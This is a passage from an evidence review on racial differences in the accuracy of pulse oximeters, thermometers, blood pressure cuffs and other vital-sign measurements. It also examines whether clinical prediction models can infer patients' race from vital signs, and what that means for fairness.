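Parr and colleagues combined 15 studies with more than 730,000 paired readings, including the Michigan and veterans' data. When patients were counted, occult hypoxemia affected 9.5% of Black patients and 6.4% of White patients, and the pooled ratio was 1.67. When paired readings were counted, it appeared in 6.0% of readings from Black patients and 2.5% of those from White patients, and the pooled ratio was 2.31. The second method counts a patient with twenty readings twenty times, and the two results also come from different sets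 of studies. For patients of Asian, Latino, Indigenous and other backgrounds taken together, the ratio to White patients was 1.39.

The direction of the difference is consistent across these studies, but the absolute rates vary widely. Parr and colleagues calculated that the true rate for Black patients in a similar new study could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 52%. They also judged every study to be at moderate risk of bias. Benner and colleagues calculated from the physics that melanin should give Black patients 2.1 times the risk of White patients. Melanin could therefore account for a disparity of about the observed size, but the calculation doesn't prove that it accounts for all of it.

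### Oximeters that read too low

In EquiOx, another study that measured skin tone, researchers at a San Francisco hospital recorded bedside oximeter readings while staff took blood, 1,760 times in 631 intensive care patients. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment*, the median reading was too low in every skin tone group, including dark skin, by 1.7 points overall. Readings were less low on dark skin than on light skin, by 0.5 points after adjustment.

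In Healio's *Accurate pulse oximetry ‘challenging’ in critically ill patients; skin pigmentation a factor* (2025), Carolyn Hendrickson, who led the study, says this still matters because readings that err low protect patients by alerting staff to trouble early, and patients with dark skin had less of that protection. One reading in five was too high, and the American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* reports that these were more common in patients with dark skin.

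The patients' oxygen levels probably explain much of the apparent contradiction. In *Prospective Clinical Study of Pulse Oximeter Errors in Hospitalized Patients*, Hendrickson, Bickler and colleagues wanted to measure the error in hypoxemic patients, but the median saturation was 98%. An oximeter can't display more than 100%, so at 98% it has little room to err upward. The EXAKT devices also read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones. Hendrickson suggests that the differences between groups are probably larger at lower saturations, which would help explain the bigger disparities in hospital records.

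EquiOx also allows a rare comparison of skin tone and race in the same patients. After adjustment, readings averaged 1 point higher in Black patients than in White patients, twice the difference between dark and light skin. Readings also averaged 1 point higher in Asian patients and 0.6 points higher in Hispanic patients than in White patients. If pigment were the only cause, we would expect Black patients' readings to differ more from those of Asian and Hispanic patients. Imperfect skin measurements could obscure this pattern, but recorded race may also reflect differences in health or circulation.

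An oximeter error that grows as oxygen falls also makes drops in oxygen look smaller than they are. If an oximeter is accurate at 96% but reads 1.5 points high at 91%, a true drop of 5 points shows up as 3.5. This may matter in sleep clinics, where staff often use a drop in oxygen to decide whether an interruption in breathing counts. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which scoring by oxygen picked up about 20% fewer of the interruptions seen in airflow in Black participants than in White participants. Oximeter error is one possible explanation, but smaller real drops in oxygen among Black participants would have the same effect.

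### Studies that found little or no difference

Half of the 18 prospective studies of patients in Martin and colleagues' review found no inaccuracy related to skin tone. Some of them had little chance of finding any. The largest had 400 patients in Australia and New Zealand, only one of whom had dark skin. Another tested 100 patients with dark skin and none with light skin, and most had an SaO2 above 95%, where the effect should be smallest. Several others had 50 participants or fewer.

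In a study of 225 children with low oxygen, the 20 African American children were less likely than the others to have inaccurate readings. The group was small, and no other study in the review found less error on darker skin, but the findings are not entirely consistent.

Two of the main oximeter makers, Medtronic and Masimo, have also reported reassuring results. Their analysts reanalyzed the companies' laboratory tests and found no difference in measurement bias related to skin tone. The Masimo work, *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, compared healthy Black and White volunteers, so it doesn't show how the oximeters perform in sick patients. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* combined nine studies of one device, with more than 10,000 data points. The only significant difference between dark and light skin was 0.28 points, at saturations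 of 70 to 80%.

Masimo has since sponsored an intensive care study called INSPIRE. RT, a trade magazine for respiratory therapists, carried the company's announcement of results from the first 50 patients. Researchers in South Carolina obtained 80 usable pairs from 49 of them and found no occult hypoxemia. The overall ARMS was 1.47 points, well below both the FDA's limit of 3 and the 3.9 in EquiOx.

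These results are encouraging for that oximeter, but 80 pairs, only 41 of them from patients with dark skin, can't rule out a problem. Even if we treat those 41 pairs as independent, finding no cases among them is compatible with a true rate as high as 7%. The company announced a plan for 502 patients, but an April 2026 DecenTrialz entry, *Investigation of Skin Pigmentation Effect on Performance of Masimo Pulse Oximetry (INSPIRE)*, gives a target of 152. A rare event like occult hypoxemia will be hard to study with so few patients.

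INSPIRE also found a difference between skin tones. The median error was −0.2 points on dark skin and −0.9 on light skin, a gap of 0.7 points, which the researchers considered too small to matter clinically. Pologe and colleagues, who were testing a rival laser design, measured a gap of 0.8 points on the same Masimo model. Other studies have found gaps of much the same size:

| Evidence | Groups compared | Gap in average or median error (percentage points) |
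|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, pooled | Dark and light skin | 1.5 |
| Shi and colleagues, pooled | Black and White | 1.0 |
| Veterans' wards | Black and White | 1.7 |
| EXAKT | Dark and light skin | 0.6–1.5 |
| EquiOx | Dark and light skin | 0.5 |
| EquiOx | Black and White | 1.0 |
| INSPIRE | Dark and light skin | 0.7 |

The pooled figures are differences between group averages, and they are less certain than they look. Shi and colleagues had data on only 221 people with dark skin, whose readings averaged 1.1 points too high, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 1.9. Martin and colleagues thought the studies were too different to pool. Still, researchers with opposite interests have found similar gaps. They disagree mostly about whether a gap of around one point matters, which depends on how close a patient is to a threshold and how much the readings vary.

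### From home devices to hospital monitors

EXAKT tested five cheap, battery-powered oximeters made for home use. It did not test the hospital oximeters that the patients also wore, which were connected to their bedside monitors. Prediction models mostly use readings from hospital equipment, so EXAKT provides limited evidence about them. Miss rates vary so much even among these five similar home devices that it would be a mistake to apply any of those rates to a hospital monitor.

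Two studies provide separate evidence that hospital oximeters share the problem. *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* tested two models in wide clinical use, one from Nellcor and one from Masimo, on 146 volunteers in a laboratory, where weak circulation seemed to worsen the effect of dark skin. In a 2018 study of 394 intensive care patients in Australia and New Zealand, Ebmeier and colleagues used hospital oximeters from Masimo and Philips and found a difference of 2.4 points between light and dark skin. However, they graded skin tone by eye on the Fitzpatrick scale, and the margin of error put the difference anywhere from 1.2 to 3.6 points.

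Smaller studies with better skin measurements found errors in the same direction. Fawzy and colleagues (2024) measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer in 12 intensive care patients and found that an FDA-approved hospital oximeter read considerably too high in those with darker skin. Hao, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of Skin Tone on Pulse Oximetry in Critically Ill Patients*, also found differences in performance, especially at darker skin tones, but did not settle how much of the error comes from skin tone rather than other factors. The first premise therefore seems to hold for hospital oximeters in general, but the size of the error on any particular monitor remains uncertain. Most hospital databases rarely record which oximeter produced a reading, so they don't help resolve this uncertainty.

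## Temperature, blood pressure, heart rate and breathing rate

Pulse oximeter error has a physical explanation, and a blood test can show how large it is. For temperature, blood pressure, heart rate and breathing rate, researchers usually lack an explanation for the error, a test to measure it, or both. The studies are also fewer and smaller, and some of the differences they find between racial groups may be real physical differences rather than measurement errors.

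### Forehead thermometers

A forehead thermometer measures the infrared radiation that skin gives off. Hospitals commonly use the temporal artery type, which a nurse sweeps across the forehead, where an artery runs close to the surface. The device keeps the highest reading and corrects for heat the skin loses to the room. An oral thermometer instead uses a probe under the tongue.

Bhavani and colleagues at Emory University compared the two methods in *Racial Differences in Detection of Fever* (2022). The patients all had a suspected infection, and each had a forehead and an oral reading taken within an hour of each other. These are the shares with a fever of 38°C or more, along with the odds ratios that the medical news site HCPLive reports:

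| Group | Patients | Fever by mouth | Fever by forehead | Odds ratio, forehead against mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2,031 | 13.2% | 10.1% | 0.74 |
| White | 2,344 | 10.2% | 10.8% | 1.07 |

Forehead readings showed nearly a quarter fewer fevers than oral ones in Black patients, while the two methods roughly agreed in White patients. A real difference in body temperature between the two groups can't easily explain this, because it should affect both readings in the same patient.

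The cause is less clear. The researchers suggested that skin emissivity might play a role (Emory University, 2022). Emissivity is the share of the theoretical maximum radiation that a surface gives off at a given temperature, and for skin it is about 0.98. By the standard law of heat radiation, a forehead at 34°C in a room at 22°C would read about 0.1°C lower if its emissivity were 0.97. An error that small could still move some patients below a fever cut-off. But *A Data-Driven Framework for the Assessment and Mitigation of Clinical Measurement Disparities* (Martins, 2024) cites a study of 65 healthy people that found no significant difference in emissivity between skin tones. The Emory team also suggested poor technique, such as too short a sweep, which would make readings too low. To explain the result, however, poor technique would have to be more common with Black patients.

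Martins repeated the analysis on intensive care records from MIMIC. Forehead readings again showed fewer fevers than oral readings in Black patients at most cut-offs, and more in White patients. But only 67 of the 530 pairs of readings came from Black patients, and none of the differences in that group was statistically significant. At a cut-off of 38.3°C, the gap in that group was almost 6 percentage points, or about four readings. These results are consistent with the Emory result but provide only weak additional evidence for it.

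*Are all thermometers equal?* (Ravi, Vithyananthan and Saidu, 2022) compared thermometers in 200 adults at a hospital in Kano, Nigeria. The temporal artery thermometer read higher than the oral one, the opposite of what we would expect if dark skin always made temporal artery thermometers read low. A contactless forehead thermometer read lower than the oral one. The study had no light-skinned group for comparison, but it shows that two devices aimed at the same forehead can err in different directions.

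### The trouble with oral temperature as a reference

Bhavani and colleagues compared two imperfect types of thermometer, so their study can't prove which one was wrong. Exergen, which makes one of the two types, the temporal artery thermometer, argues in *Critical Error in Bhavani Paper Puts Black Patients at Risk* that oral and rectal thermometers miss fevers in Black patients. The company relies on a one-page item in the same journal, and the item's first author, Francesco Pompei, is Exergen's chief executive.

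This is hard to reconcile with the Emory figures, in which oral readings found more fevers in Black patients than forehead readings did. If the oral thermometers were missing fevers, the forehead thermometers were probably missing even more, unless many of the oral fevers were false or the two methods detected fevers in largely different patients.

Exergen does have a point about oral thermometers in general. In a study of 987 emergency patients summarized by NEJM Journal Watch, oral readings detected only 37% of rectal temperatures of 38°C or more, while temporal artery readings detected 71%. Oral readings wrongly showed a fever in 1% of patients without one, compared with 8% for temporal artery readings. Fast breathing may partly explain why oral readings miss fevers. Martins cites a finding that it can lower oral temperature by about 1°C for every 25 extra breaths a minute, and patients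 with serious infections often breathe fast.

A database can also contain unequal errors because staff use different thermometers on different patients. Dunbar, writing for the medical digest JournalFeed, describes a 2025 study of children in emergency care. Forehead readings disagreed with oral or rectal readings about fever or abnormally low temperature in 26% of 1,526 pairs. Children aged 12 or under had two to three times the odds of a missed fever that older children had. Black patients had 27% higher odds of getting only a forehead reading. Even if forehead thermometers miss fevers equally often in every group, a group that gets only forehead readings more often will have more missed fevers in its records.

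The evidence for a racial difference in forehead readings is suggestive but rests mainly on one large study. A better test would measure patients' skin tone and compare both thermometers with core temperature.

### Blood pressure cuffs

Most automatic blood pressure machines use the oscillometric method. The cuff inflates until it stops blood flow in the arm, then slowly deflates. Each heartbeat makes the cuff pressure wobble slightly, and the wobble is largest when the cuff pressure is near the average pressure in the artery. The machine uses a manufacturer's formula to estimate the upper (systolic) and lower (diastolic) pressures from the pattern of wobbles. The method doesn't use light, so skin pigment has no obvious way to affect the reading.

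Arm size affects the accuracy of blood pressure readings. According to the AMA's *For accurate BP measurement, one cuff size does not fit all*, earlier studies of badly fitting cuffs used devices that rely on listening to the artery, which work quite differently from automatic machines. Ishigami, Charleston and colleagues (2023) therefore tested an automatic machine in *Effects of Cuff Size on the Accuracy of Blood Pressure Readings*, using different cuffs on the same people in random order. A regular cuff read 4.8 mm Hg too high on people who needed a large cuff and 19.5 mm Hg too high on people who needed an extra-large one. It read 3.6 mm Hg too low on people with small arms, according to a summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians.

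In a hospital, a falsely high reading can hide a dangerous fall in blood pressure. A patient with a true systolic pressure of 98 mmHg should get 2 points on NEWS2. If a cuff that is far too small adds 19.5 mmHg, the chart shows about 117 and the patient gets no points. The trial tested people living in the community, though, so the error may be different in seriously ill patients.

A badly fitting cuff can cause a large error in one patient while adding little to the average difference between races. Ali, Abu Salman and Cohen (2026) report in *Disparities in Blood Pressure Measurement* that 57% of Black and 51% of White US adults with high blood pressure need a large or extra-large cuff. If staff used a regular cuff on everyone, and the additional 6% of Black patients all needed the extra-large size, the average error would be only about 1.2 mm Hg higher in Black patients (0.06 × 19.5). The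 difference would be larger if Black patients who need a bigger cuff are also more likely to need the biggest. That seems likely, because 12% of Black adults and 7% of White adults have arms outside the range of the cuffs supplied with popular home devices. Arm shape matters too, because a cuff wide enough for a thick, short arm may not fit above the elbow.

The best reference for a blood pressure cuff is an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery that measures pressure directly. Comparisons of the two show that the cuff's error depends on the pressure. *Intraoperative Invasive Blood Pressure Monitoring and the Potential Pitfalls* reports that cuffs tend to read too high when pressure is low and too low when it is high, with errors big enough to have changed treatment in as many as 20% of critical care patients. In *Brachial Blood Pressure Invasively and Non-Invasively Obtained Using Oscillometry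 and Applanation Tonometry*, cuff readings of systolic pressure switched from too high to too low at 125 mm Hg. The average arterial pressure was 146 mm Hg, and the cuff read about 8 mm Hg too low.

This alone could make the error differ between groups. On a straight line through those two points, a group with a true average of 130 would have an average reading of 128, and a group with a true average of 140 would have an average reading of 134. A real gap of 10 would look like a gap of 6, even though the cuff gives the same reading for two people with the same pressure. Comparisons of cuffs and arterial lines that separate patients by race or skin tone are hard to find, so it's uncertain whether any racial difference would remain among patients with the same pressure and the right cuff.

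Unlike cuffs, most cuffless devices estimate blood pressure from light, so pigment may weaken their signal. They also often need calibrating against a cuff, which can pass on the cuff's errors. *Skin tone and diagnostic equity in contactless blood pressure screening* (Dasa and Davies, 2026) reports on a test of a camera-based app on adults with dark skin at three Nigerian hospitals. Ali and colleagues report that the app's readings agreed poorly with a cuff and that it failed more often on the darkest skin. The study had no light-skinned participants, so it can't show how much of the poor agreement was due to pigment. US guidelines advise against using cuffless devices to diagnose or manage high blood pressure, and the devices have little bearing on models trained on older hospital records.

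### Heart rate from electricity and from light

Heart rate is probably the least worrying vital sign. In intensive care it usually comes from chest electrodes, which pick up the heart's electrical signal, and that signal does not depend on skin color. But the finger oximeters on ordinary wards measure heart rate with light, and so do wrist devices, which usually use green light.

An optical sensor calculates heart rate from the timing of each pulse, whereas an oxygen reading also depends on how deep the dip in light is. Melanin can dim the signal considerably without affecting the heart rate count, as long as the device can still detect each beat. If the signal gets too weak, the device may miss beats, count noise as beats or record nothing.

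In *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) had 28 healthy adults rest, cycle and recover while wearing an Apple Watch, a Garmin wristband and a SlateSafety armband, with a chest strap as the reference. They measured skin tone with a colorimeter. Darker skin did not significantly increase the average heart rate error on the Apple or Garmin device, and it added only about 1 beat a minute on the SlateSafety.

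The gaps in the data are more worrying. The SlateSafety armband lost 20% of its readings for no apparent reason, and 85% of the missing ones came from the ten participants with dark skin. Nearly half of their readings were missing, compared with about 5% for everyone else. These participants made up only 36% of the group but accounted for 56 to 62% of the extreme errors on each device. Mulholland and colleagues removed these errors before calculating accuracy, so the reassuring averages leave out the worst readings. But with only ten people, one or two badly fitting armbands could account for much of the difference.

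Missing readings can affect a model as much as wrong ones. When training prediction models, Martins replaced any missing heart rate with 80 beats a minute, the middle of the normal range. Filling gaps with a normal value is common, but if readings go missing more often in one group, it makes that group's sickest patients look healthier.

Other studies haven't settled the question. Mulholland and colleagues cite a review of ten earlier studies of wearables, in which four found less accurate readings on darker skin, four found no difference and two had mixed results. All ten graded skin tone by eye. In *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, Singh, Bennett and colleagues (2024) found only four suitable studies of wearable pulse rate, with 176 people in total, compared with 23 studies of oximetry with nearly 60,000. Neither review provides much evidence about the heart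 rate shown on a hospital oximeter.

### Breathing rate

Nurses usually judge breathing rate by eye, so any error that differs between groups would have to come mainly from what staff do. These readings can easily be wrong. If a patient takes 22 breaths a minute and a nurse counts for 15 seconds and multiplies by four, the nurse will count five or six breaths and record 20 or 24. On NEWS2, a rate of 20 scores 0 points and a rate of 24 scores 2. A nurse who estimates instead of counting may record a normal-looking 16 or 18.

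If staff counted breaths carefully for some patients and guessed for others, depending partly on race, the accuracy of the records would differ by race. This could happen if, for instance, nurses were quicker to suspect that something was wrong with White patients. But this is a hypothesis, and testing it would require comparing nurses' entries with a reliable count in each racial group. There is currently too little evidence to assume either that breathing counts are equally accurate across races or that they aren't.

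### When the difference is real

Groups can also have different readings because their bodies differ. Bongers, Tovar and colleagues (2025), in *Skin melanin is associated with body temperature regulation in humans and mice*, note that several US studies have found higher oral temperatures in Black patients than in White patients. They measured skin tone and oral temperature in 275 intensive care patients and found that patients with darker skin tended to have slightly higher temperatures. The correlation was 0.17, so skin tone accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Once they adjusted for race, neither skin tone nor race was significantly associated with temperature, perhaps because the two overlap so much.

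They also found that pigmented mice were 0.2 to 0.3°C warmer than albino mice of the same genetic background. This makes a real effect of pigment more plausible, but results in mice may not apply to hospital patients. The human study used only oral thermometers, so the difference it found could come from the mouth or the thermometer rather than from core temperature.

The evidence for a real difference is much stronger for blood pressure. Black adults in the US have the highest rates of high blood pressure and tend to develop it younger. Ali and colleagues say that genetics and biology alone don't explain the difference, and they point to social conditions and unequal health care. Even accurate daytime readings can miss high blood pressure during sleep, which Ali and colleagues say affects more than 40% of Black adults and about 20% of White adults.

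A model's builder needs to know which kind of difference is in the data. Suppose that systolic readings in group B average 10 mm Hg higher than in group A, and that a hospital wants an alert whenever true pressure is 100 or below. A patient in group B has a reading of 105:

| Why group B reads higher | Patient's true pressure | If the builder leaves the reading alone | If the builder subtracts 10 |
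|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure really is higher | 105 | No alert, correctly | False alarm |
| Cuffs are too small | 95 | Missed case | Alert, correctly |

The hospital's records could look the same in both situations, so the builder can't tell them apart by comparing group averages. The builder would need a reference measurement in the same patients, or at least a record of which cuff staff used. Even if the cuffs caused the difference, subtracting 10 from everyone in group B would make the readings too low for patients who had the right cuff.

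A real difference in blood pressure between groups may also need attention. A pressure of 105 may be normal for someone who usually has 110 but a serious drop for someone who usually has 150. If high blood pressure is more common in group B, a single alert level will miss more of these drops in that group, even if the cuffs are perfectly accurate. It makes more sense to give the model each patient's usual pressure, where the hospital has it, than to subtract a fixed amount for race, which would be wrong for the many people in group B who have normal blood pressure.

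## Whether a model can tell a patient's race from vital signs

If vital signs differ between racial groups, because of faulty readings or real differences in health, a model might be able to predict a patient's race from them. Developers often leave race out of prediction models to prevent the models from treating groups differently, but this does little if the other inputs reveal race. Velichkovska and colleagues tested this by training models to predict race from vital signs alone. The models did much better than chance, and the researchers concluded that vital signs pose "a significant risk to equitable clinical decision-making". The result is fairly convincing, but the study doesn't provide enough evidence for the conclusion.

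### How the study worked

The researchers kept 10,763 of the 200,859 admissions in eICU. These patients were adults who survived the first 24 hours, had a recorded race or ethnicity, and had at least two readings of heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. They had blood pressure readings from both a cuff and an arterial line, and oxygen saturation readings for both SpO2 and SaO2. Of these patients, 85% were White, 10% Black and 5% Hispanic.

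The researchers then matched Black and White patients on gender, admission diagnosis, age (within five years) and APACHE IV, a score of how ill an intensive care patient is. This left 844 patients in each group. They trained logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models on summaries of each patient's first day of readings. Each model learned from four-fifths of the patients and predicted the race of the rest, and the researchers repeated this until every patient had been in a test group. These are some of the average AUCs for telling Black patients from White patients:

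| Inputs | Logistic regression | Tuned XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| All four vital signs | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| SpO2, heart rate, breathing rate | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| SaO2, heart rate, breathing rate | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| SpO2 and SaO2, heart rate, breathing rate | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Cuff pressure, heart rate, breathing rate | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Arterial-line pressure, heart rate, breathing rate | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Arterial-line measurements only | 0.62 | 0.64 |
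| How often staff measured each sign | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Results varied between test groups, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04, so small differences in the table mean little. The tuned XGBoost model also reached 0.74 when distinguishing Hispanic from Black patients and 0.67 when distinguishing Hispanic from White patients, but those comparisons used only 222 and 392 patients per group, respectively.

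The model has an AUC of 0.74 and classifies race correctly for about two in three patients in a sample that is half Black. If it were equally accurate for all the Black and White patients before matching, it would label about 3,700 of them as Black, but only 19% of those 3,700 would be Black. The model is therefore a poor way to identify anyone's race, but even weak information about race could shift a clinical model's average predictions for a group.

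### Most of the signal comes from the oximeter

Using only SpO2, heart rate and breathing rate, the models predicted race almost as well as the best model did using all the inputs. When SaO2 replaced SpO2, the AUC fell to 0.60. SpO2 also differed significantly between the groups, while SaO2 did not. This suggests that the models mostly detected oximeter error.

An error of the size seen in patients could be enough for a model to tell a patient's race. Suppose patients' average readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points in each group. If one group reads 1 point higher, the readings alone distinguish the groups with an AUC of 0.64. With a gap of 1.7 points, as on the veterans' wards, the AUC is 0.73.

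Some of the drop from 0.72 to 0.60 may reflect how few blood gas measurements patients have. eICU stores a monitor reading every five minutes, or up to 288 a day, according to its *vitalPeriodic* documentation. A patient needed only two SaO2 readings to enter the study. A daily average or minimum based on two readings is much noisier than one based on many monitor readings, so it would predict race less well even if the oximeter were perfect.

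It's also odd that adding SaO2 to SpO2 didn't help. If oximeter error is the main clue, a model with both values should be able to compare them and detect the error more easily. It probably didn't help because the models received daily summaries rather than pairs of readings taken at the same moment. So the study doesn't directly show that the models were detecting the error.

The logistic regression results are also puzzling. The AUC was 0.73 with the SpO2 set but only 0.61 with all four vital signs, which include everything in that set. Extra inputs can make a model slightly worse by adding noise, but a drop this large suggests a technical problem, such as a fitting procedure that stopped too early. A simple weighted sum of a few readings predicts race about as well as complex models do, but the 0.61 makes it look as though only complex models can.

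An earlier version of the study, from 2022, seems to contradict the oximeter explanation. The team reported that oxygen saturation was highly predictive of race even when it came from blood gases. However, eICU's table of monitor readings has a column labeled "SaO2" that actually contains SpO2, according to a warning in the database's documentation. The 2022 version doesn't specify which column the team used. If the team used that one, the supposed blood gas values were oximeter readings, and the result doesn't contradict the oximeter explanation.

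### Other possible clues to race

The models still reached 0.64 with only arterial-line measurements, so oximeter error can't be the whole explanation. Real differences in blood pressure probably contribute. Cuff and arterial-line pressures were about equally informative, which is hard to explain if the models were relying on errors in the cuff readings.

*Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026) gives first-day averages for 383 Black and 3,560 White intensive care patients. Black patients had a higher mean blood pressure (82.2 vs. 77.8 mm Hg), heart rate (87.3 vs. 84.8) and breathing rate (19.4 vs. 18.5). If the three signs were independent and followed bell curves, a model using them to predict race would have an AUC of about 0.64. This calculation shows that modest differences are enough to tell the groups apart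 better than chance, though its agreement with Velichkovska and colleagues may be partly luck because the patients were not matched for age or severity.

A model might also predict race from the effects of a hospital's equipment on vital signs. Hospitals differ in their monitors, oximeters and treatment habits as well as in their patients' racial makeup, and Velichkovska and colleagues did not match patients by hospital. In the 2022 version, the best AUC was 0.75 in eICU, which covers many hospitals, but 0.65 in MIMIC, which covers one. The gap fits this explanation, though the MIMIC sample was also smaller.

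Faulty readings could also have helped the models predict race, if sensors failed more often in one racial group or in the hospitals that treated more of its members. The matched patients' records include heart rates of 0 and 300 and an SpO2 of 0, although all the patients were alive that day. A single false zero can greatly change a patient's minimum and variance, both of which the models used.

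Matching patients on APACHE IV can create a racial difference in vital signs or hide a real one, because the score is partly based on vital signs. Suppose a Black patient and a White patient both score 60. The Black patient gets 20 points for kidney failure and 40 for abnormal vital signs, while the White patient gets 5 and 55. If kidney failure is more common among the Black patients, matching on the total will select Black patients with healthier vital signs. The model will then detect a difference that the matching helped create.

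The patients were also unusual. Only about 5% of eICU admissions met the study's requirements, and doctors mostly use arterial lines in patients who are unstable or having major surgery. If doctors used the lines at different stages of illness in Black and White patients, the groups in the study would differ even if Black and White patients in general did not. The researchers acknowledge this possibility.

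Age is a less likely explanation. The matched Black patients were younger (typically 59, against 63), but when the researchers matched 1,064 patients on exact age, the AUC rose slightly to 0.78.

The result for heart failure is harder to explain, because oximeters should still err on darker skin in patients with that condition. The tuned XGBoost model had an AUC of 0.50 for these patients, no better than guessing, and the best of the other models reached only 0.57. The AUCs were also only 0.60 to 0.62 in patients with high blood pressure, although the researchers describe performance there as similar to the main result. The models had fewer patients to train on in these subgroups, which may be part of the reason, but the signal is clearly less dependable than the main result suggests.

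### Attempts to repeat the finding

The study seems to have no published reply. The closest to an independent replication is Liao and Voldman (2023), *Learning and DiSentangling Patient Static Information from Time-series Electronic HEalth Record (STEER)*. They used the whole series of measurements in MIMIC, not just vital signs, and distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.83.

Liao and Voldman also trained neural networks to predict either death or SOFA scores, without giving them race. They then trained a second model to predict race from the networks' internal values. Its AUC was 0.77 to 0.81 in MIMIC, and 0.71 to 0.77 when they applied the same models to eICU without retraining. MIMIC comes from one Boston hospital, so the models can't have learned which eICU hospitals treat more Black patients, and hospital differences are unlikely to explain all of the signal. But the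 networks used many measurements besides vital signs, so the result doesn't confirm how much race information is in vital signs alone.

The earlier paper *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reported that models identified race from chest X-rays with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body mass index, while body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55. Vital signs predict race much less accurately than X-rays do.

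*Deep Learning Discovery of Demographic Biomarkers in Echocardiography* (2022) found weaker results in heart ultrasound. It concluded that models predicted race from other characteristics, such as illnesses, that were more common in one group. It also warned that results like these could mislead people into thinking race reflects distinct biological features. The same caution applies to vital signs, since an oximeter error or a higher rate of untreated high blood pressure can reveal race without any inherent biological difference between races.

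### Containing race is different from using it

A model can contain information about race without using it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, point out that two tasks can rely on the same features with different weights. For example, a model might use blood pressure and heart rate to predict shock. A second model could weight the same two numbers differently to guess race. Its success wouldn't show that race had affected the shock predictions.

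If a model uses the information about race in vital signs, the effect can be good or bad. For example, an oximeter might be accurate in group A but read 2 points too high in group B, with the two groups equal in size. A model that estimates true oxygen saturation from the reading alone can do no better than subtract the average error, 1 point, from every patient's reading.

Now suppose the other vital signs let the model guess a patient's group correctly 60% of the time, which is about what an AUC of 0.64 allows. It can subtract 1.2 points from patients who look like group B and 0.8 from the rest:

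| What the model knows | Average error, group A | Average error, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reading | −1.00 | +1.00 | 2.00 |
| The reading and a trace of race | −0.96 | +0.96 | 1.92 |
| The reading and the patient's group | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This model uses a small amount of information about race, and it treats the two groups slightly more equally as a result. Without that information, its estimates would be worse for both groups.

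Suppose a model predicts which patients doctors will move to intensive care, and that in the past, among equally ill patients, doctors moved 60% of group A and 40% of group B. With the same trace of race, the model learns to predict 52% for patients whose vital signs look like group A's and 48% for those whose vital signs look like group B's. If the hospital uses those predictions to decide who gets a bed, it will repeat some of the old inequality.

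The vital signs reveal so little about race that the average gap between the groups is only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 20 in the doctors' decisions. If the model could guess the group correctly 90% of the time, the gap would be 12.8 points. So how much the vital signs reveal matters a lot, as does what the model learns to predict. An AUC for predicting race measures only the first, so it would be the same for the helpful model and the harmful one.

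### Why deleting an input doesn't solve the problem

Deleting recorded race would not change either of these models, because neither used it as an input. It would also rule out the option in the last row of the table, where the model is given the patient's group and can correct the error completely.

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) used real data to study a model of colorectal cancer risk in which the quality of family history records varied by race. Adding race improved the predictions and increased the share of Black participants in the high-risk group. However, *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms* mentions concerns that including race could reinforce racial profiling or make inequalities look like fixed facts.

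Deleting SpO2 would remove the oximeter's error, but on an ordinary ward it would usually remove the model's only information about a patient's blood oxygen. The remaining data would still contain information about race, since the AUC for predicting race from blood pressure, heart rate and breathing rate, without oxygen readings, was 0.64. The intensive care model would also still learn from the doctors' unequal decisions.

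Those decisions are the real problem in that example, just as past spending was for the algorithm that judged need by the cost of care. According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, Black patients had used less care largely because they faced barriers to getting it. The remedy in such cases is to predict something closer to need, such as how ill patients become.

A more ambitious approach is to remove information about race from all the inputs at once. Liao and Voldman tried to separate this information from what their model used to predict SOFA scores. In their best version, the typical error in the score rose from 1.69 to 1.76 points, about 4%. They mainly measured how well the separated part predicted race, which doesn't show that the remaining part had stopped predicting it.

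Whether using a trace of race is objectionable may also depend on the decision. *Predictably unequal* distinguishes between predictions that help patients choose a treatment, such as whether to take a statin, and those that decide who receives something scarce, such as a donor organ. Patients choosing a treatment want the most accurate prediction, but when a resource is scarce, a lower score can deny someone a benefit. Estimating oxygen saturation is more like the statin decision, while allocating intensive care beds is more like the organ decision.

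### How to test whether a model uses race

Researchers have studied whether models can tell a patient's race most closely in chest X-rays. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined six chest X-ray models in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. Race could be identified from the models' internal values with an average AUC of 0.83. The researchers subtracted the part of those values that varied linearly with race, then retrained the final step that detects disease. The AUC for detecting disease fell by only 0.0015 on average. Gaps in AUC between racial groups averaged 0.069 and were not related to how much the models depended on race.

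The method removes only the simplest traces of race from the vital signs. A more flexible model could still predict race from the altered values with an AUC of 0.91. This shows that information about race is hard to remove and could still affect predictions.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that models for detecting disease in X-rays, eye images and skin images contained substantial information about race, sex and age, and linked this to unequal performance between groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a way to check for such a link by varying how much information about a characteristic a model contains and seeing whether its fairness changes. If fairness stays the same, the information probably isn't causing the inequality.

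Velichkovska and colleagues couldn't run a test like this because their models predicted only race. A useful follow-up would train models to predict a clinical outcome, such as death or deterioration, and compare their recall in Black and White patients with and without the information about race in the vital signs.

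## How a measurement error passes through a prediction model

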